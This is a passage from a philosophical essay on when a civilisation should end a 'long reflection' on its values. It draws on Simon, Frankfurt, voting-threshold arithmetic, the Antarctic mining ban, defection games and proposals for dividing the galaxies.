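In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon described a way of choosing that avoids most of this calculation. A person who satisfices decides what would be acceptable, looks at options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* gives the example of someone booking a hotel for a conference who wants one under $150, within five miles, with at least three stars and a continental breakfast. They do not need to know which hotel is best or whether another hour of searching would find it.

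Rawls's satisfactory plan is a similar idea, and settling for one could save a civilisation a lot of time. Suppose people work out one new plan for the galaxy each century, with the plans' quality spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they accept the first plan above 0.9, on average they will wait 1,000 years and get a plan with a quality of about 0.95. Waiting for one above 0.99 would take 10,000 years on average and raise the average quality by less than 0.05.

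Simon's method has weaknesses that matter more when choosing a future for galaxies than when choosing a hotel. The conference-goer ignores anything not on the list, such as a rewards programme. If nobody listed the interests of digital minds, a plan that enslaved them could pass. The method also doesn't measure how far a plan exceeds the requirements, so people would accept a barely adequate future if they considered it before a wonderful one.

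Setting a fixed requirement in each respect also means that a strength in one can't make up for a shortfall in another. The conference-goer would turn down an excellent $100 room six miles away and might end up in a mediocre one at the top of their price range. This looks foolish when booking a hotel, but it may be an advantage in ethics. Many people think that no amount of pleasure elsewhere could make up for slavery, and a fixed requirement prevents a clever calculation from overriding that judgement.

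Choosing the requirements is another decision, so the regress returns. Simon held that behaviour is procedurally rational if it results from appropriate deliberation. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* argues that we should assess an action separately from the deliberation that produced it. That seems right for a long reflection. People might have excellent reasons to stop in year 3,000, given everything they could have known, and then do something terrible. They would deserve less blame than people who had rushed, but that would not help the inhabitants of the galaxies.

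### Checking a sum

Another answer to the regress came out of a debate about what makes a person's desires their own. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that someone could then ask which of these higher desires, the ones about other desires, to care about, and so on without end. He wrote that simply refusing to go any higher was arbitrary.

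Frankfurt replied in *Identification and wholeheartedness* (1988, first published in 1987) by comparing such a person to somebody checking a sum. She adds up a column of figures, then adds it up again and gets the same total. She could keep checking, but her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one. *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* (Peeters 2016) explains that Frankfurt thought further checking would be futile at this point, so she has a reason for deciding to stop. Watson's charge would have been fair if she had stopped because she was bored.

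A person can stop checking an answer without being certain of it. In the lecture notes *Identification*, Holton (2009) reads Frankfurt as saying that she decides no further checking is warranted, and she can do this while admitting that she might one day have reason to revise the answer. Frankfurt seems to require that she expect later reviews to confirm it, but Holton wonders whether even this is necessary, or whether she could settle on an answer without being confident that her decision to stop checking would last.

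Frankfurt's reply removes one bad argument for a civilisation to reflect forever. To stop, people need good reason to expect that more checking would lead to the same conclusion. They do not need to prove that their checks were adequate, and then that the proof was adequate. They arguably have good reason already in the case of whether slavery is wrong, since the old defences look worse each time somebody examines them.

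Much of the sum-checker's confidence comes from how arithmetic works, though. If she slips one time in 20, and two slips produce the same wrong total only one time in ten, two matching totals will be right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But if she misread a figure when copying the column, she will get the same wrong total however often she adds it up. A civilisation that re-examines its values starting from the assumptions it was brought up with risks the second kind of mistake, and a thousand reviews may give it little more assurance than two.

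The sum-checker can also predict her own future checks fairly well. But the people who review a civilisation's conclusions in year 6,000 will not be the people who reached them in year 5,000, and they may apply different standards. The earlier generation could make later reviewers more likely to agree by controlling what they learn at school. It would then be right to expect every later review to confirm its conclusions, but this agreement would be no evidence that the conclusions were right.

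Frankfurt's later account would make this worse. Peeters reports that in 1992 Frankfurt explained identification in terms of satisfaction, a state in which a person has no tendency to change their condition. A society that had taken the drug against sadness might fit this description, and so might one too tired to argue. The earlier account is more useful here because it requires a reason to think further inquiry would change nothing, and contentment alone doesn't provide one.

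Deciding for a whole civilisation also means overruling people. Frankfurt says that someone with conflicting desires can side with one and treat the other as an "outlaw", a desire they may still feel but no longer consider acting on. Peeters doubts that anyone can disown a desire this way, and compares doing so to self-deception. In a civilisation, the outlaws would be groups of people whose desires hadn't changed and who might have been right. A person may become wholehearted by pushing aside a jealous impulse, but a society that pushed aside its dissenters would only appear wholehearted.

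A series of such decisions also doesn't always produce a coherent result. Holton imagines somebody who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the loser of each contest is eliminated, the winner depends on which contest comes first. C wins if the first contest is A against B, and A wins if it is B against C. In one person, these circular preferences would be a sign of confusion, but three groups with sensible preferences can produce the same circle when they vote.

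Finally, the sum-checker can recheck her figures tomorrow if something begins to bother her. Frankfurt's reasoning works well for closing an inquiry that people could reopen, but much less well for launching ships that nobody could call back. If a critic finds a misread figure 300 years after a civilisation has closed the question of what animals feel, it matters a great deal whether the ships have launched.

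## Deadlines, votes and agreed fallbacks

Even a civilisation that had checked its values carefully would need somebody with the authority to end the deliberation and let the ships leave. People could agree that reflection should end once the drawbacks of continuing outweigh the benefits, but argue for centuries about whether that point had come. A procedure fixed in advance would settle who decides, how many votes are needed, and what happens if they never agree.

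Letting the inquirers decide when to stop would be unwise. They would know best how far the inquiry had got, but their jobs and standing would depend on it. An elected assembly would have less reason to prolong the inquiry, but it would answer only to living voters, who might benefit from stopping early even if this harmed their descendants. A society could combine the two approaches by having inquirers and outside critics report on which questions were still open and how much people were still changing their minds, and then having everyone vote on whether to act.

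A large majority doesn't guarantee the confidence that Ord asks for. If everyone is 60 percent sure that settlement is right, and for the same reasons, they may all vote for it and still be only 60 percent likely to be correct. But a rule requiring nine votes in ten means that few people will feel cheated by the result or try to stop it by force.

People would also have to settle who can vote. If digital minds could vote, a faction of them with 10 percent of the votes could reach 90 percent by making 80 copies of each member. Excluding all digital minds would prevent this, but it might deny a vote to some of the beings with the most at stake.

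### How the default decides

Suppose people vote once a century on whether to end the restraint, and ending it takes a two-thirds majority. If 65 percent want to end it and 35 percent like the static world, the 35 percent can keep the restraint in place for as long as those shares hold. Now suppose instead that continuing takes a two-thirds majority, and that 65 percent want to continue while 35 percent want to stop. The 35 percent can then end the reflection at the first vote, against the wishes of nearly twice as many people.

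| Rule | Share needed to keep the restraint | Share needed to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity to end | one person | everyone |
| Two-thirds to end | just over a third | two-thirds |
| Simple majority to end | half | just over half |
| Two-thirds to continue | two-thirds | just over a third |
| Fixed deadline, no extensions | nobody can keep it after the date | nobody can end it before the date |

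People can correct a mistaken decision to keep the restraint by voting again in the next century, but they can't recall the ships once they have lifted it. This is a good reason to require a large majority to lift it.

Repeated votes make such a rule weaker than it looks, however, because the side that wants to end the restraint has to win only once. If each vote had a 2 percent chance of reaching two-thirds in a wave of enthusiasm, the chance of at least one success in 100 votes would be 87 percent. Requiring two successful votes in a row, a century apart, would cut that to about 4 percent if the waves were independent.

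In *The Precipice*, Ord suggests delays and large supermajorities for choices that would close off many others. Since he has particular options in mind, different choices could have different rules. Founding a few self-sufficient settlements in the solar system might need only a simple majority, while launching self-replicating probes might need three-quarters in two votes a century apart. A minority of 35 percent could then block the probes, but not decisions that need only a simple majority. It would still have a veto over most of the future, since nearly all the resources that humanity could ever use are in other galaxies.

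### When people come to love the restraint

Hanson argues that if change were prevented for a long time, people would get used to a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see it as proper or even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal. He thinks there is a very real possibility that the regime would then continue forever.

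Whether his fear comes true depends on how attitudes spread and on the voting rule. Suppose 10 percent of the population initially want to keep the restraint whatever the inquiry finds, and 1 percent of the rest join them every 25-year generation. They would exceed a third of the population after about 750 years, half after 1,460 and two-thirds after 2,470. In the earlier cost-benefit model, with a hazard rate of 1 in 10,000 and the exponential curve, the best time to stop was after about 2,200 years. By then, the rest of the population could still end the restraint under a rule that required two-thirds to continue it, but not under either rule that required a majority to end it.

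These rates are invented, and opinion could move the other way if young people grew bored. Most human societies changed slowly by modern standards, which suggests that people can live with a static world. But few people in those societies knew of an alternative, while members of a long reflection would hear one described before every vote.

One remedy is a threshold that falls over time. If ending the restraint required 90 percent support at first, and the requirement dropped by ten points every 1,000 years, a steady 65 percent majority could end it in year 3,000. But if fondness for the static world spread as it does in the model, only about 60 percent would still be open to ending the restraint by year 1,000, when 80 percent would be required. The threshold would have to fall faster than support.

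Stocker asks why anyone would ever want to stop. People might want to continue partly because they love philosophy, but they might also value the life that the restraint made possible, such as the quiet or the absence of a race to the stars. Lifting the restraint could destroy that life. They might be right to value it, but it would be hard to tell whether they were or had just grown used to it. A society could look for evidence by letting some communities change much faster than others, reversibly, and asking people who had lived in both kinds.

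*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the concern that a static society might also become worse at thinking. In that case, voters in year 5,000 would be worse judges of when to stop than the people who wrote the rules. A deadline is attractive here because it doesn't rely on the later voters.

### Deadlines and renewals

A fixed deadline would end the restraint even if everyone had grown fond of it. It would also end the restraint if people were a few years away from learning whether digital minds can suffer. Allowing extensions would solve this problem, but then the extension rule would matter more than the date. If a simple majority can extend the deadline, it amounts to a simple-majority vote held at long intervals.

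A date can also set the earliest time for an act. In a 2026 interview published by 80,000 Hours, MacAskill proposes that nobody should settle other star systems before 2100. He argues that society isn't yet able to decide how to govern or divide up space, and that those who leave first may be impossible to overtake. The rule would prevent a rushed decision, but people would still have to decide in 2100 whether to go, and they could delay endlessly. A society worried about both rushing and delay could set an earliest date for settlement and a later date on which the ban would lapse unless a large majority renewed it.

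Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* recommends starting with periods short enough that governments might agree to them. The country leading in AI could pause its most advanced work for a month, then extend the pause by another month, and later by several. Or, once it had human-level AI safely under control, it could invite delegates from every country to spend a month writing a constitution for the new era, covering matters such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AIs have. If a month was too short, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. The whole process might take only months, or thousands of years if people wanted to do all the reflecting themselves instead of deferring to AI advisers.

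For a long reflection to grow out of short periods, the periods would have to lengthen. If the first lasted a month and each was twice as long as the one before, 14 periods would cover more than 1,300 years. That would take 13 renewals, and if each had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 51 percent. Reaching 1,000 years one month at a time would take nearly 12,000 renewals. Even if each had a 99.9 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about six in a million.

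Longer periods also give bad leaders more time to secure their position. Forethought describes how a world government that was secure in power for 10 years could use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40, until nobody could remove it. For the first few renewals, a patient reflection and a growing dictatorship might look much the same. It would help if leaders could not vote on renewals that extend their own power.

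### The Antarctic mining ban

Governments have already written one moratorium with detailed rules for ending it. The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in Madrid in 1991, bans all mineral activity in Antarctica except scientific research. The ban has no expiry date, although people often say it expires in 2048, 50 years after the protocol came into force.

Article 25 sets out how the ban could end. The consultative parties, the states with a vote on Antarctic affairs, can amend the protocol at any time if they all agree. From 2048, any one of them can call a conference to review it. The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of all the parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current consultative parties, including all of those 26, have ratified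 it.

The mining ban also continues unless a binding legal regime is in force for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms, so governments can't lift the ban first and work out the rules afterwards. But if the conference adopts an amendment that hasn't taken effect within three years, any party can give notice and leave the protocol two years later.

Seven of the original 26 states can thus stop an amendment at the conference. After the conference adopts one, a single state can block it by refusing to ratify, but its refusal would soon free all the others to withdraw. A lone objector can delay the majority for a few years but cannot bind it forever, which partly answers Hanson's worry about vetoes.

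A long reflection could copy several of these features. It could keep the restraint as the default, fix a date from which anyone may demand a review, and require settlement rules to be in place before the first ship leaves. Copying the exit clause would be dangerous, though. Other countries could still protect the rest of Antarctica if one left the protocol and opened a mine, but if one group left the long reflection and launched self-replicating probes, there might soon be little left to protect.

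The protocol also gives special powers to particular states, and few states have lasted even 1,000 years. It isn't a hard test of whether a ban can last when states are tempted to break it, because mining in such a cold and remote place would be extremely expensive.

### Defection

The temptation to break away would be much greater with galaxies at stake. Stocker compares a group that does so to the Allies, for whom it may have been rational to develop nuclear weapons before the Axis powers could, despite the danger to humanity. Fear that others will leave gives each group another reason to go, so he concludes that everybody would know the reflection had no chance of finishing.

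A small example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose there are two groups, and each gets the following payoffs:

| | The other group waits | The other group breaks away |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 |
| Break away | 8 | 4 |

If a group thinks the other group will break away with probability q, waiting is worth 10(1 − q) and breaking away is worth 8(1 − q) + 4q. Waiting is better only if q is less than one third. With more groups, they would need to trust one another more. If a single defector would spoil the reflection for everyone, a group facing ten others should wait only if each of them was less than about 4 percent likely to leave. With 100 others, the limit would be about 0.4 percent.

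Stocker is right that fear of defection can cause defection. But in this example, if each group trusts the other to wait, both do best by waiting, and the reflection can continue.

His conclusion does follow if a group gets 12 instead of 8 for leaving while the other waits. Each group then does better by leaving, whatever the other does, so they end up with 4 each when they could have had 10. A penalty of 5 for leaving would fix this, because a group that left would get 7 instead of 10 if the other waited, and −1 instead of 0 if the other left.

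Someone has to be strong enough to impose the penalty. Stocker thinks this would take authoritarian institutions, which people would have to create before the reflection meant to decide whether such institutions were acceptable. Some groups might leave for fear of oppression if enforcement seemed too heavy, while enforcement that seemed too light might lead others to try to disarm their rivals before those rivals could defect.

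Groups might defect for reasons other than a race to claim galaxies. Some might take part in good faith and then leave when they saw the argument going against them, and others might be so sure of their values that they saw no point in reflecting. A guaranteed share of the final outcome could persuade a disappointed group to stay, but it would do little to satisfy fanatics who wanted everything.

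### The lock-in paradox

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill calls the underlying difficulty the lock-in paradox. People may have to fix some institutions and ideas in place to stop one set of values from taking over permanently. A society with no fixed rules would leave its future to whichever group was best at gaining power, which might be the group least interested in reflection. Liberal societies face a similar problem when they refuse to tolerate movements that would abolish tolerance.

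In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill uses "lock-out" to mean fixing in place a process that is deliberately open-ended. His examples are the ban on early settlement and the United States Constitution, which at its best protects free speech and allows people to experiment. The term is useful, but people would disagree about where it applies, since even a world government that suppressed every rival could claim to be keeping humanity's options open.

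It would be safer to make as little as possible permanent. The body that enforced the ban on settlement might have the power to inspect rockets and stop launches, but no power over schools, the press or the date of the next vote. Its officials could serve short terms even if the ban lasted for centuries, so replacing them would never leave a gap in which somebody could launch. MacAskill also counts explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open, but if the ban lapsed for even a few years, someone might launch.

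People would also need a rule for changing the rules. Suppose that ending the restraint takes two-thirds of the vote, but a simple majority can amend that requirement. Then 51 percent can lower the threshold to 50 percent and end the restraint the next day. If amending it takes unanimity, one person can keep the two-thirds requirement in place forever, even if everyone else now thinks it is a mistake. Requiring the same two-thirds for an amendment avoids both problems, although Hanson's 35 percent would keep their veto. This rule also fits Ord's view that a commitment to protect the future should be very hard to overturn but not absolute.

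### Dividing the galaxies

If people continued to disagree, an agreed fallback could take effect in place of a final answer. It might give control to whichever coalition won a vote, or it might divide the resources. Division is more likely to keep the losing side from breaking away. Suppose a group with a third of the votes expects to get nothing under the majority's plan, and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of seizing everything if it breaks away. It has good reason to do so unless the fallback guarantees it something, and it would value a guaranteed third of the galaxies more than the gamble.

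In the 2018 podcast interview quoted by MichaelA, MacAskill's version was to divide the galaxies equally among 10 billion people and then let them trade. He assumed a total of 10 trillion galaxies, or about a thousand each. According to Ord, only about 20 billion are within humanity's reach, so each person would get about two. Two galaxies still contain billions of stars, and the division would be just as fair.

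An equal division among people alive on a certain date might encourage parents to have more children just before it. People born a year later would own nothing unless somebody left them a share. MacAskill wasn't sure whether anyone could enforce the division far into the future.

A fallback also influences negotiations long before the deadline, because nobody has to accept a compromise that is worse for them than the fallback. If the fallback is to leave the galaxies empty, people who fear what settlers might do have no reason to bargain. If it is to divide them equally, a small group that expects to do badly in any compromise can stall until the deadline. So it would be best to choose the fallback early, when few people can predict which side they or their descendants will be on.

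Division has a less obvious drawback, which MacAskill explained to 80,000 Hours using the idea of a moral public good, something many people care about a little for moral reasons, such as relieving poverty. Suppose 10 billion people own two galaxies each, and each person values a galaxy used for their own projects at 1 and a galaxy used for a shared good at 0.001. If they all pooled their galaxies for the shared good, each would get 20 million. But any one of them could gain 2 by keeping their own galaxies, and would lose only 0.002 from the shared good. If everyone did this, each would be left with 2.

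MacAskill doubts that advanced AI would solve this problem. People could back out of an agreement at the last moment, or even alter their own preferences so that they no longer cared about the shared good. A government with the power to tax could prevent this. Alternatively, people could set aside some galaxies for shared purposes before dividing the rest, but they would have to agree on the purposes.

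### Trade and threats

After a division, people could trade what they had for what they wanted more. In the Forethought essay on convergence and compromise, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that one group turns the Milky Way into a familiar kind of utopia while another uses all the other galaxies to maximize total wellbeing, as total utilitarians want. If the first group places 90 percent of all value on the Milky Way and the second values every galaxy equally, splitting everything in half would give each group 50 percent of what it wanted. Trading would give the first group 90 percent and the second almost 100 percent.

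This works because the groups want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect much smaller gains from trade between groups that value every extra galaxy as much as the last but disagree about how to use it. In their example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie has more to gain by trading with Claudia than with Bob, even though her values look closer to Bob's.

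Two utilitarians with different ideas of bliss are in the same position as Annie and Bob. Each can have half the galaxies, and they gain by instead filling all of them with one kind of life only if both consider that life more than half as good as their favourite. Hedonists and people who value wisdom might both gain by creating beings who are blissful and wise. MacAskill guesses that such combinations will be uncommon, because on each view the best things may be far better than anything similar to them.

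The two philosophers also make a rough guess about how much such people would control. If one person in 1,000 had altruistic values, they might make up one in 100 of the people who wanted as many resources as possible. If they held the right view but could gain nothing by trading with the others, they would achieve perhaps 1 percent of what was possible.

Even a disappointing division can be better than a fight. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues that groups with different values may all expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one of them takes everything. If two equally strong groups fought a war that destroyed a fifth of the resources, each could expect 40 percent of the original total, while a peaceful, equal split would give each 50 percent.

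Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. In another of Forethought's examples, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Bob is worse off than if he had never met her, whether or not he gives in. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that this kind of extortion was his biggest worry about spreading power widely and letting people trade.

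Threats could do enormous damage even if people seldom carried them out. Suppose 1 percent of all resources went into carrying out threats, the rest went to good uses, and the same amount of resources did 100 times as much harm when used for threats as it did good when used well. The total would be 0.99 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than an empty universe. People with the downside-focused views that Gloor describes might reasonably prefer to prolong the reflection until someone found a way to prevent extortion.

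An agreed settlement could ban torture and other cruelty everywhere, which would remove many of the worst threats. But Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a majority might use the same power to outlaw the highest goods. It compares this to the ban on psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might say prohibits some of the best experiences people could buy. A fixed list of forbidden acts would limit the majority's power, but whoever wrote the list would have to know in advance which acts were cruel.

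### A constitutional convention

Viatopia is MacAskill's idea of a society on course for a very good future that nobody can yet describe. In an interview summarised in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), he now compares it to a constitutional convention, such as the American one of 1787. The members of that convention agreed on a way of making decisions that left room for experiment, without trying to settle what the country should finally become. A long reflection could likewise end with an agreed constitution for the galaxies, even if people still disagreed about what was valuable.

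The history of that convention also shows that a default rule may offer little protection. Under the Articles of Confederation, the agreement then in force, any change needed the consent of all thirteen states. The delegates ignored this and wrote that their constitution would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified it. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, held out until 1790, when the new government was already running. A determined majority might override the veto that Hanson fears in the same way, but it might just as easily override a supermajority rule that was the only thing preventing a terrible mistake for humanity.

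The delegates also barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment that would have changed this sooner. Congress banned the trade from the first day of 1808, so the deadline worked as written. But the enslaved people had no vote at the convention, and slavery remained legal in parts of the country until 1865. A convention on the galaxies could fail animals and digital minds in the same way, by reaching a compromise that suited everyone present.
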